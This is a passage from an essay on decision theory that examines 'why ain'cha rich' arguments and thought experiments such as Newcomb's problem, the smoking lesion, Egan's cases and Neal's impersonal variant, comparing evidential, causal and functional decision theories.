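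A follower of EDT has a good answer, part of which Wells gives himself. In Bluecomb, players already know their own eye colour, so they learn nothing more about the box from their choice, and EDT recommends two-boxing. The followers of the two imaginary theories also have different information about their prospects. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the player doesn't already know what the predictor found.

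Wells therefore looks for a game in which everyone has the same opportunities but followers of EDT still end up poorer. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which would be pointless in an ordinary game.

But a reliable predictor has also forecast whether she will pay, and it controls a light. It turns the light on if the box has the cheque and it forecast that she would take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box has the invoice and it forecast that she would pay. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to set the light. The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

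If the predictor is perfect, EDT assigns these values, leaving out the fee:

| What the player knows | Taking the box for free | Paying $3,000 for the box |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the light | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| The light is on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| The light is off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

Suppose the light is on. If the player pays, the predictor must have forecast this, and an invoice in the box would have meant the light was off. The box must therefore hold the cheque, and she has $3,000 after paying. If she takes the box for free, the light would be on in every game with a cheque and in half of those with an invoice, so the chance of a cheque is only two-thirds and her expected gain is $2,667.

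A follower of EDT will therefore pay $3,000 whether the light is on or off. If she foresees this, she will pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT has the same chance of a cheque, since a coin decides it, but she looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that the game could be any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two players are not in the same position when they decide whether to pay the fee, because each knows which theory she will follow afterwards. Weatherson answers that players in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since the two-boxer expects an empty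 box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If a difference in expectations makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also makes the original argument unfair. This seems right, and it leaves defenders of EDT with a weaker case against CDT.

Another defence is that followers of EDT lose only because they can't commit themselves in advance. If they could, they would choose to look at the light and take the box for free anyway. Wells points out that followers of CDT can't commit themselves either, yet they don't lose money.

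### A game that followers of EDT foreseeably lose

Weatherson's own example doesn't depend on what the players expect to do later. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses whether the coin landed heads or tails. The demon gets a point for guessing correctly. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

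| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Before the toss, the demon predicts the player's plan for each result with almost perfect accuracy. If he expects the same announcement either way, he learns nothing from hearing it, so he guesses at random. He also guesses at random if he hears an announcement he didn't expect.

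On heads, every theory recommends "Up", which pays at least 40 when "Down" pays nothing. On tails, the expected payoffs depend on the demon's prediction of what the player says on tails:

| Player says on tails | Demon predicted "Up" | Demon predicted "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If the demon predicted "Up", he guesses at random. The player then gets 40 or 28 for saying "Up", an average of 34, and 0 or 44 for saying "Down", an average of 22. If he predicted "Down", he takes "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so the player gets 40 or 44.

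A follower of EDT assumes the demon predicted whatever she does, so she compares 44 for "Down" with 34 for "Up" and says "Down". Over many games she gets 40 on heads, because her announcement reveals how the coin landed, and 44 on tails, for an average of 42.

The advice of CDT is less clear, because neither announcement is better whichever prediction the demon made. Weatherson counts four families of views among causal decision theorists about such cases. He chooses a version by Dmitri Gallow, which here amounts to adding up each row. "Up" wins by 74 to 66. Followers of this theory say "Up" on both heads and tails, so the demon always guesses at random. The four possible payoffs are equally likely, and their average is

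(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

The follower of EDT therefore does much worse, and could have predicted this. On tails, she does better by 10 on average. But saying "Down" on tails lets the demon identify heads, so on heads she gets 40 instead of an average of 220.

Replacing the prize of 400 with x makes Weatherson's point clearer. The average for Gallow's theory becomes (108 + x) ÷ 4, which is above 42 only if x is more than 60. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to say on tails, when the player has already missed the prize. Neither theory's advice at that point depends on x, but the size of x determines which theory has richer followers. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the why-ain'cha-rich argument. He doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong, and he notes that Gallow's theory does worse in Newcomb's problem.

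Defenders of EDT could reply that *among players with the same information*, those who take the act EDT recommends never get less on average than those who take another. On tails, players who say "Down" get 44 and those who say "Up" get 34. On heads, everybody says "Up". EDT loses only when someone adds up the results of both situations. Whether this reply works depends on which players it is fair to compare.

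### Which players face the same choice

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius that raises the same question. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 percent of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win.

If you learn that you will win your bet, EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If you learn that you will lose, it recommends the Red Sox again, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. But people who always bet on the Red Sox lose 70 cents a game on average, while people who follow CDT and bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents.

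Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts. Ahmed later argued that an outcome counts as foreseeable only if the player can foresee it from her evidence when she chooses. Those who bet on the Red Sox do better both among players who know they will win and among players who know they will lose.

Schwarz finds this sense of "foreseeable" legitimate but asks why it should be the standard. He objects that it makes EDT a premise of the why-ain'cha-rich argument, much as "expected return" did in the version Wells criticised.

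Defenders of EDT who use this standard must also explain why they end up poor when both boxes are transparent. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this problem as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes in the ordinary game, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Both once faced transparent boxes, saw no million, and left with $1,000. A third player, Fred, saw the million and took only the box containing it. Erica thinks Fred was wrong to leave the $1,000, even though he ended up richer than she did. Chloe asks why Fred's riches aren't evidence of his rationality if Erica's are evidence of hers.

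Erica replies that people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred saw a full box and she saw an empty one, so their results aren't comparable. In the ordinary game, she and Chloe had the same evidence. Chloe answers that she and Erica had different amounts of money in front of them, so comparing their results is unfair too.

Each side's rule for grouping players favours its own theory. Ahmed groups them by their information, so one-boxers win the ordinary game and two-boxers win the transparent one. Schwarz compares players only when everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the boxes, so two-boxers win both games by $1,000. Followers of FDT group together everyone who faces the game under its general description, so one-boxers win both. Schwarz admits he can't justify his grouping without begging the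 question, and he thinks nobody else can either.

Chloe nevertheless tries to find a connection between riches and rationality that a two-boxer could accept. She first proposes that a choice is irrational if people who make it would earn more by choosing differently in the games they can expect to face. Over many games, most of Chloe's opaque boxes will be empty and most of Erica's will be full, but for either of them, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more per game than taking one. By this test, one-boxing is irrational and two-boxing isn't.

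Erica objects with a case in which a predictor with 80 percent accuracy puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects you not to choose. If you always choose black, you average $20, but white would have averaged $80 in the same games. The same is true with the colours reversed, so Chloe would have to call both choices irrational. She eventually concludes that a rational person is one who creates wealth in the long run, not necessarily one who ends up with the most. This preserves a link between success and rationality, but Erica has no reason to accept Chloe's measure of success.

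### Electric shocks at Newcomb University

Adam Elga's *Newcomb University* tests whether people will trust average results when the consequences change. Professor Causey, a follower of CDT, keeps putting his finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts that someone will touch it, it gives a shock if touched and a slightly worse shock, from a distance, if not touched. If it predicts that nobody will touch it, it gives no shocks, and anyone who touches it hears a pleasant melody.

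Touching the outlet is better whichever prediction it made. But Causey gets a shock every time he touches it, and he knows of nobody who has ever heard the melody. First-year students, who haven't taken his course, walk past unharmed.

A week later, a visitor called Ms. Neutra meets Professor Evidentia, a follower of EDT, who prepares to fire a stun gun at her for her own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire. It left Neutra alone if it predicted that Evidentia would, and gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't.

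| | Device predicted a shock | Device predicted no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentia shocks Neutra today | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
| Evidentia refrains | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

Refraining saves Neutra a shock whatever the device predicted. But people whose hosts refrain will almost always have had 20 shocks, while people whose hosts fire almost always get only one, so EDT recommends firing. Evidentia covers her ears when Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, because either answer would remove her reason to fire.

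A one-boxer who mocks Causey because outlet-touchers suffer more shocks should notice that the averages support Evidentia too. If average results were enough to show what is rational, shocking Neutra would also be rational, and kind. Elga's professors point out that the two situations have the same structure.

Causey can say in his defence that the outlets he approached would have shocked him anyway, and that he chose the milder shock. Evidentia's defenders can say that she doesn't know what Neutra remembers, and that everyone agrees she should refrain if she finds out. These are the same replies the two camps give about the boxes.

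### Correlations measured in laboratories

The games so far are imaginary. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) replaces the predictor with a correlation that physicists can measure.

Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a row of sealed boxes, and each box has a red and a green button. For each matching pair of boxes, they press one button each, and each box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. A game-show host multiplies the two numbers and averages the products separately for each combination of colours. If RG is the average when Alice presses red and Charlie presses green, and so on, the score is

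F = RR + RG + GR − GG.

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take $1,000.

Suppose that every box already contains a red and a green marble with fixed numbers. Call Alice's numbers a and a′ and Charlie's b and b′. For one pair of boxes, the four products combine to give

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′).

Since b and b′ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the numbers are unrelated to which buttons people press, F can't average more than 2. But in quantum mechanics, measurements on pairs of entangled particles can give a value of about 2.83, and experiments regularly exceed 2. John Bell discovered in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts violations of limits like this.

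The host tells Alice that the boxes predict which buttons she and Charlie will press and contain marbles to match those predictions. If she believes him and follows CDT, she treats the number of marbles in each box as unaffected by her choice and calculates that she will score at most 2. So she takes the $1,000, even though she has seen almost everyone who plays win a million.

Physicists disagree about what explains the real correlations. On some views, one measurement influences the other at a distance, or a later choice influences an earlier state, and CDT would then agree with the quantum predictions. Cavalcanti thinks CDT would disagree with them if the particles and the experimenters' choices had a common cause (superdeterminism), or if the correlations had no cause. He argues that a follower of CDT should give these last two views at least a small probability. No experiment could reduce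 that probability to zero, because all the views fit the same data.

But a small probability of superdeterminism wouldn't make her decline this game. If she gives it a 2 percent chance and otherwise expects the quantum result, playing is worth about $980,000 to her. The host would have to offer her a large sum for not playing, such as $990,000, to exploit her doubt. She would take it, while someone who trusted the measured correlations would play and almost certainly win a million.

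In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper reply mainly to a similar argument by Ahmed and Adam Caulton. They deny that bets on these experiments are Newcomb problems, because the choice of bet neither affects the outcome nor provides evidence about it. In their view, CDT concerns any lawlike dependence in nature, whether or not it is causal in a deeper sense, so its followers should use the chances that experiments support. They also object that Ahmed and Caulton require someone who believes in correlations without causes to treat the two outcomes as independent, though that person denies that they are.

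This defence is convincing if the correlations have no cause. It is less convincing under superdeterminism, where something in the past fixes both Alice's choice of button and the numbers on the marbles. That case is very close to Newcomb's problem, and Cavalcanti allows that a follower of CDT could repeat Lewis's reply that the riches are reserved for the irrational. The laboratory data show that the correlations are real, but everyone already accepts the predictor's record in Newcomb's problem. Replacing that record with a measured one therefore doesn't show that a player should base her choice on it.

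### Theories that put success first

Some philosophers avoid the charge of inconsistency by making success the test of rationality from the start. In the 1980s, David Gauthier argued that people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who share that disposition, and that acting on it is rational even when the act itself leaves them worse off. Christopher Meacham later proposed that an agent should act as she would originally have wanted to bind herself to act. Before the predictor makes its forecast, even a follower of CDT would want to bind herself to taking one box.

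Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT in a similar way. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky recommends looking at which agents leave with the most money before deciding what to call reasonable. He adds that an AI that follows CDT and can change its own program would rewrite itself to one-box if it expected to meet the predictor.

Weatherson's game doesn't refute theories that judge each act by the rule it would have been best to adopt. He objects that followers of EDT and Gallow's theory ignore the prize of x after tails, so they can't consistently let that prize decide between their theories. People who judge acts by the best rule to adopt don't ignore x. Weatherson exempts their theories from his conclusion, although he thinks other arguments count against them.

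Success-first theorists still have to say which successes count. In Schwarz's discussion of FDT, a blackmailer threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you pay $1. FDT recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who predicts well rarely threatens people who would refuse. But among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent might reasonably count the threats it would avoid as successes. The engineer would also have to consider the agent's environment, since someone might be determined to punish followers of FDT.

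In Schwarz's second case, a man is sure that having a child would make him miserable. He would still rather exist miserably than not at all, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT advises him to have a child. Followers of CDT in his position remain childless and have better lives. A defender of FDT could reply that the man would not exist if the man's father had followed CDT, so the dispute is again about whom to include in the comparison.

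### What counts as winning

In *Winning isn't enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) object more generally to a claim they often hear, that we can choose between CDT, EDT and theories like FDT by seeing which one "wins". They consider four things this might mean, and find that none settles much without principles that don't rest on success.

If winning means avoiding strategies that are certain to leave you worse off than some alternative, then agents with very different beliefs and methods of deciding can all win. An agent meets this standard if she behaves as though she had some set of probabilities and goals, whatever they are.

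It might instead mean doing well in the long run, after trying many strategies and keeping those that work. This requires that the agent can observe the results and try again without limit. Clifton and DiGiovanni work on AI safety, where some mistakes may be irreversible and nobody can observe all the long-term effects of a decision.

A third possibility is to use whatever method has worked in the past, but a good record is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work is still present. Trusting your gut may work for judging people's characters and fail for picking stocks. So we need beliefs about why a method worked, and we can't keep supporting those beliefs forever by citing the records of the methods that produced them.

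Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right. Clifton and DiGiovanni think this use of "wins" abandons judging acts by their consequences. They conclude that we also need principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and that we accept these principles because they seem right on reflection.

A success-first theorist could answer that Newcomb's problem leaves much less room for doubt, because everyone wants money and can observe it, and the predictor's accuracy is given. Suppose an engineer knows that her agent will play the game once, and she has to program it before the predictor examines it. She can't hold the forecast fixed, because it doesn't exist yet and her program will influence it. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT would all tell her to build a one-boxer. Winning has a clear meaning here and picks out a single choice.

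Clifton and DiGiovanni could accept this, since the example specifies everything they say a theorist has to specify. If the engineer didn't know which games her agent would play, she would need beliefs about how common each one was, and a record of past games would support those beliefs only if future games were similar. The answer also doesn't settle the original dispute that Lewis discussed, because a follower of CDT can build a one-boxer for the engineer's reasons and still believe that, once the predictor has sealed the boxes, the agent would be $1,000 richer if it took both.

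## Judging whether a thought experiment can settle a disagreement

Comparing winnings does not settle the disagreement between followers of EDT and CDT, because they also disagree about which players to compare. Philosophers more often argue from judgements about particular cases. They describe a situation, decide what a sensible person would do in it, and reject any theory that recommends something else.

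Horwich (1985) explained in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* why this method has trouble here. In familiar decisions, EDT and CDT recommend the same act. For example, if you want tea, you should put the kettle on, because doing so causes the water to boil and is also good evidence that it will. Our confident judgements about such choices support both theories equally, so to choose between them we need cases where they recommend different acts. People's judgements about those cases tend to differ too.

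### How people divide

The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* collects figures from a 2009 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, and from a 2012 survey of LessWrong users. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a second survey of philosophers, from 2020, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives that survey's figures for specialists.

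| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 60% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 70% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 10% |

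Two-boxing is more common among specialists, which might mean that people come to favour it as they understand the problem better. But students may pick up the view from their teachers, or people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to specialise. The LessWrong figures have a similar problem. They come from a post by a one-boxer, who notes that nearly everything on the forum about decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it.

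Confidence doesn't show who is right either. In a separate poll on the forum, most respondents said they were at least 99 percent confident in one-boxing, while nearly three-quarters of decision theorists lean toward two-boxing. These figures are good evidence that the disagreement is real and lasting.

### Four conditions for settling a dispute

An argument from a case usually runs like this: a theory recommends some act in the case, that act is wrong, and so the theory is wrong about the principle in dispute. For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

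1. The description is full enough to fix what the theory recommends and what a sensible person would do.
2. Both sides accept the judgement about the case, or some other premise that leads to it.
3. The case isolates the disputed principle, so that nothing else in the story explains the judgement.
4. A person can accept the judgement without already accepting one of the competing theories.

Newcomb's problem itself is poorly suited to settling a disagreement. Sjölander remarks that its exact wording varies from author to author, and most versions don't explain how the predictor works. The two sides judge the problem differently, and they usually defend their judgements by repeating the reasoning of the theory they already hold. A version in which the opaque box held stolen money would also lack isolation, because someone might refuse the box for reasons that have nothing to do with decision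 theory.

A thought experiment that meets all four conditions should persuade anyone who follows the argument. One that meets only some of them may still settle a narrower question or persuade some of the parties.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion problem has an initial advantage over Newcomb's problem because nearly everyone makes the same judgement about it. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal writes that, as far as he knows, everybody accepts that a person in this situation should smoke. Even Ahmed, who defends EDT, thinks this is clear. Since EDT seems to recommend abstaining, the case looks like a refutation of EDT.

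The standard reply, the tickle defence, is that a smoker who has noticed her craving (the "tickle") learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting the cigarette. The simulated population with cravings showed that this is correct if the lesion leads to smoking only through a craving she notices.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes a more general version of the defence. If you follow EDT, your probabilities and desires determine your choice, so anything that influences the choice must do so by influencing them. Once you know what they are, you learn nothing more about the choice's causes from the choice. By this argument, EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem too.

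Gallow gives three reasons why the defence won't always work. People don't always know their own probabilities and desires. Even when they do, they may not know exactly how these will lead to a choice. EDT is also supposed to judge the choices of people who don't follow it. Someone who opens a door on a game show without thinking has learned nothing from deliberation that would make her choice uninformative, so EDT would still count leaving a prize behind as the rational choice for her.

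Neal doubts that the tickle defence explains why people approve of smoking. He suspects that they approve because they notice that smoking does no harm, and that defenders of EDT thought of the tickle afterwards. He may well be right about the psychology, but this doesn't show that EDT gets the case wrong, because a theory can reach the right answer through reasoning that people don't ordinarily use. The tickle defence shows that the case doesn't isolate the disputed principle, since both theories recommend smoking on the most natural reading of the case.

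Neal therefore removes the tickle. In his version, everybody has the same desire to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. The lesion produces this correlation by making people more likely to reason in a way that favours smoking, as followers of CDT do. A smoker has no unusual urge that would already indicate the lesion, so her decision is evidence that she has it.

Ahmed thinks such a lesion is absurd. He argues that if the story is at all realistic, people with the lesion also smoke more when they have never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT don't disagree about what those people should do. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells also objected that rational people all use the correct decision rule, so a lesion couldn't affect which rule they use. Neal replies that they would have to be infallible as well as rational,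 and decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people can make lasting mistakes about decision theory.

These replies seem enough to make the case coherent. Neal supports his verdict with a more ordinary example. Suppose you noticed that people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones, perhaps because one gene affects both. You would hardly make foolish decisions to avoid cancer.

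But a follower of EDT can resist the example. She doesn't think abstaining is foolish in Neal's version, because there abstaining leads her to expect better health. Neal asks how she can say this and still smoke in the ordinary version. She can answer that in that version she already had the bad news from her craving. Removing the craving isolates the principle, but it also loses the agreement that made the case attractive.

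The smoking lesion has still settled something for both sides. They agree that any version of EDT is mistaken if it leaves out what an agent knows about her own urges.

### Egan's cases against causal decision theory

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which CDT seems to give bad advice. *Egan and Agents* discusses the best known of them, the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, and he is fairly sure that he isn't one. But he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die.

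Egan judges that Paul shouldn't press, and the paper reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported him. CDT seems to recommend pressing, because Paul's choice can't make him a psychopath and he thinks he probably isn't one. EDT recommends not pressing, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to kill himself.

Another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion, is easier to calculate. You are aiming a gun at a despot and deciding whether to shoot. Joyce (2012) assigns shooting a value of 10 if you don't have a certain brain lesion and −30 if you do. Not shooting is worth 0. Choosing to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion, though it doesn't cause it. If x is your probability of having the lesion, CDT values shooting at

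10(1 − x) − 30x = 10 − 40x,

which is positive when x is below 0.25. If you begin with x at 0.1, CDT values shooting at 6. But as you become more inclined to shoot, you should become more confident that you have the lesion. Once x passes 0.25, CDT recommends holding your fire. If you then decide not to shoot, x falls again and shooting looks better.

Defenders of CDT use this instability to deny that the theory recommends shooting or pressing. Schwarz points out that Paul couldn't rationally decide to press, because by then he would expect pressing to kill him. Nor could he rationally decide to refrain, since he would then remain confident that he isn't a psychopath. Schwarz suggests, as one natural proposal, that CDT recommends a state of indecision rather than an act. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also examines how a person's probabilities change as she deliberates,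 and argues that Murder Lesion is no counterexample.

This defence weakens Egan's argument by questioning what CDT recommends, but Paul still has to do something when time runs out. If his indecision ends in an arbitrary choice, he may press the button. Anyone who thinks pressing is reckless will probably be dissatisfied with a theory that doesn't fault him for it.

Gallow accepts that CDT needs revising. He keeps its rule that a choice should not depend on news about how good the world already is, but thinks the choice should depend on news about how much good an act would do. On his revised theory, you compare each act with its alternative using the probabilities you would have if you chose that act.

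In Murder Lesion, suppose the probability of having the lesion is 0.9 if you shoot and 0.1 if you don't. If you shoot, you should think that shooting is worth 10 − 36 = −26, which is 26 worse than refraining. If you refrain, you should think that shooting would have been worth 10 − 4 = 6, so refraining is 6 worse than shooting. Either way, you should think the other choice would have been better, but the loss from refraining is smaller, so Gallow's theory recommends refraining. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by the value of the visible prize whichever choice you suppose you make, so the theory still recommends two-boxing.

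Gallow works through an uneven version of Death in Damascus. Death has a 90 percent chance of being in Damascus if you go there, but only a 60 percent chance of being in Aleppo if you go there. Survival is worth 10. If a is your probability of going to Aleppo, CDT values Aleppo at 9 − 5a and Damascus at 1 + 5a, so it recommends Aleppo when a is below 0.8 and Damascus when a is above 0.8. Gallow's theory recommends Aleppo whatever a is. If you go to Aleppo, you should expect to lose only 2 compared with Damascus (4 against 6), but if you go to Damascus, you should expect to lose 8 compared with Aleppo (1 against 9).

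Gallow acknowledges that in unusual decisions with more options, his theory can recommend an act that is worse than some alternative whatever the world is like. He thinks such acts look reasonable in the cases where this happens. But dominance was the original argument for taking both boxes, so a two-boxer who accepts Gallow's revision can no longer treat dominance as a rule without exceptions.

*Egan and Agents* revises EDT instead. It uses Huw Price's example of Coco, a chocolate lover whose cravings come from a state that also brings on migraines. Giving up chocolate wouldn't prevent a migraine, but EDT seems to recommend it because abstaining is a sign that he won't get one. To compare his options, Coco has to imagine both eating chocolate and abstaining. One of these imagined choices will mislead him about whether he is already in the pre-migraine state.

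When an agent can tell in advance that EDT would mislead her in this way, the paper proposes that she use the same probability for the hidden state under both options. EDT then favours the chocolate. The paper claims that this gives the intuitive answers both in Egan's cases and in cases like Coco's. But to apply the proposal, Coco has to know which facts are causally independent of his choice, and the paper admits that this borrows from CDT.

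Other philosophers question whether Egan's cases provide a new argument. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's don't either. The verdict can also depend on how a case is described. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of FDT, treats Murder Lesion as an alleged counterexample to FDT and argues that the theory gives the right verdict once the case is correctly spelled out. A follower of FDT needs to know whether the lesion affects her decision procedure or something else, and brief descriptions of the case usually leave this out.

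Egan's judgement is widely shared, which makes his cases more useful than Newcomb's problem. They give causal decision theorists who agree with him about Paul a strong reason to change their theory or to say more about how a person should revise her probabilities while she deliberates. The cases give them little reason to adopt EDT, because most of them think EDT gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem.

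### Two causal judgements in conflict

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) argues from two judgements that a follower of CDT would want to accept. Both concern determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time together fix everything that happens.

In the first case, D is the claim that a particular set of deterministic laws is true. Your evidence favours D, and you care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. Since you think D is probably true and your choice can't affect the laws, you should raise your hand.

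The second case is a Newcomb problem about the past. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with the laws in D, implies that you raise your hand now. You very much want H to be true, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down. You can't affect what the world was like in 1900. Whether or not H is true, keeping your hand down gets you a little more of what you want. A follower of CDT should therefore keep her hand down, which corresponds to taking both boxes.

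Each judgement is attractive, but they conflict. Suppose you are 80 percent confident in D and hold that figure fixed while you consider each act. If you imagine raising your hand, H must be at least 80 percent likely, because D and your raised hand together imply H. If you imagine keeping it down, H can be at most 20 percent likely, because D and your lowered hand imply that H is false. Treating the laws as beyond your influence therefore makes the probability of H, a claim about the past, depend on your choice.

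Elga proves that this problem affects every *suppositional* theory, meaning any theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that you perform it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are all suppositional, though they differ over what supposing an act involves. Write Pr<sub>up</sub> for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and Pr<sub>down</sub> for those on the supposition that you don't. The proof then comes down to a chain of inequalities:

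Pr<sub>up</sub>(D) ≤ Pr<sub>up</sub>(H) ≤ Pr<sub>down</sub>(H) ≤ Pr<sub>down</sub>(not D).

The first inequality holds because D implies H if your hand is up, and the last holds because H implies that D is false if your hand is down. The middle one follows from the second judgement, because if H were more likely supposing you raise your hand, a large enough desire for H would make raising your hand the better choice.

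The chain as a whole contradicts the first judgement. Raising your hand succeeds if D is true and keeping it down succeeds if D is false, so raising it would be the better bet only if Pr<sub>up</sub>(D) were *greater* than Pr<sub>down</sub>(not D).

A follower of EDT can easily avoid the problem by rejecting the judgement about the past, just as she rejects two-boxing. Every response available to a causal decision theorist has a drawback. She could say that under determinism her choice does influence the laws, or that the distant past would have been slightly different if she had acted differently. Some philosophers who take the latter view add that we should accept odd advice in the second case because its agent has such odd desires.

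Others revise how CDT handles options that the laws rule out. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, exclude from the calculation any combination of an act and a causal hypothesis that is inconsistent with the laws. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, thinks their proposal handles the determinism cases well but doubts that it still recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep CDT by challenging an assumption about how it applies to the two cases. She uses the fact that an agent's probabilities, and so CDT's advice, can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act.

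The judgement about 1900 depends on causal reasoning, so it would beg the question in an argument against EDT. But Elga is testing whether the commitments of causal decision theorists fit together, so he can use their premises. His proof settles for everyone that no suppositional theory can respect both judgements, but not which judgement to give up or whether to abandon suppositional theories instead. Elga doesn't choose among these replies, and admits he wishes he didn't have to.

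### Neal's impersonal problem

The last of the four arguments is meant to persuade one-boxers. Neal thinks the idea of someone foreseeing your personal choice confuses people, so he invents a Newcomb problem without it. The predictor secretly tests a sample of a population to estimate what share of the whole population would take one box, and fills everyone's opaque box if the share is above half. You know the share is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which.

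Suppose you begin by thinking the two equally likely and consider yourself a typical member of the population. If you take one box, your probability that one-boxers are the majority should be

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, while CDT still recommends two-boxing. The two theories disagree as before, even though nobody has predicted what *you* will do.

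Neal argues that one-boxers can no longer defend their choice by pointing to their greater wealth. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. If most people take one box, every opaque box is full, so two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. If most take both, every opaque box is empty, so two-boxers get $1,000 and one-boxers get nothing.

But this depends on comparing people within a single population. Suppose there are two towns of 1,000 people each. In one, 800 people take one box and every opaque box is full. In the other, 200 take one box and every opaque box is empty. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A one-boxer who doesn't know which kind of town she lives in can argue that the comparison across both towns is the right one for her, so the two sides can still disagree about whom to compare.

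Neal also has a direct argument for two-boxing. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto. If your choice is a clue to the majority's, something must explain why you and other Torontonians tend to reason alike, such as shared genes, a book that many people bought locally, or even the climate. Neal believes that if you knew the explanation, two-boxing would be as obviously right as smoking is in the lesion problem. Because he thinks this holds for every possible explanation, he concludes that you should also take both boxes when you don't know which is correct. He then applies the same reasoning to the ordinary problem with a predictor that sorts people into categories.

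John Pollock had argued similarly, using a story in which a gene explains the predictor's success. If a free test told you which variant you had, you would take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock concluded that you should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste.

EDT can recommend paying for the test. Suppose that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, and that only people who would otherwise have taken one box want the test. Under EDT, paying $500 for the test and then taking both boxes is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $500 = $900,500, compared with $900,000 for taking one box straight away. Neal finds it irrational to pay for information that won't affect what you do next, and many people will agree with him.

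Ahmed answers that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test. Anyone who assumes that this difference doesn't matter is already assuming that EDT is false.

Ahmed seems right that the argument is circular as a refutation of EDT. It relies on the principle that an act that is better in every possible state is also better when you don't know the state. As the exam example showed, this principle holds only when the states are independent of the act. EDT and CDT require different kinds of independence, so a follower of EDT can reject the step from "best whatever the explanation" to "best when you don't know".

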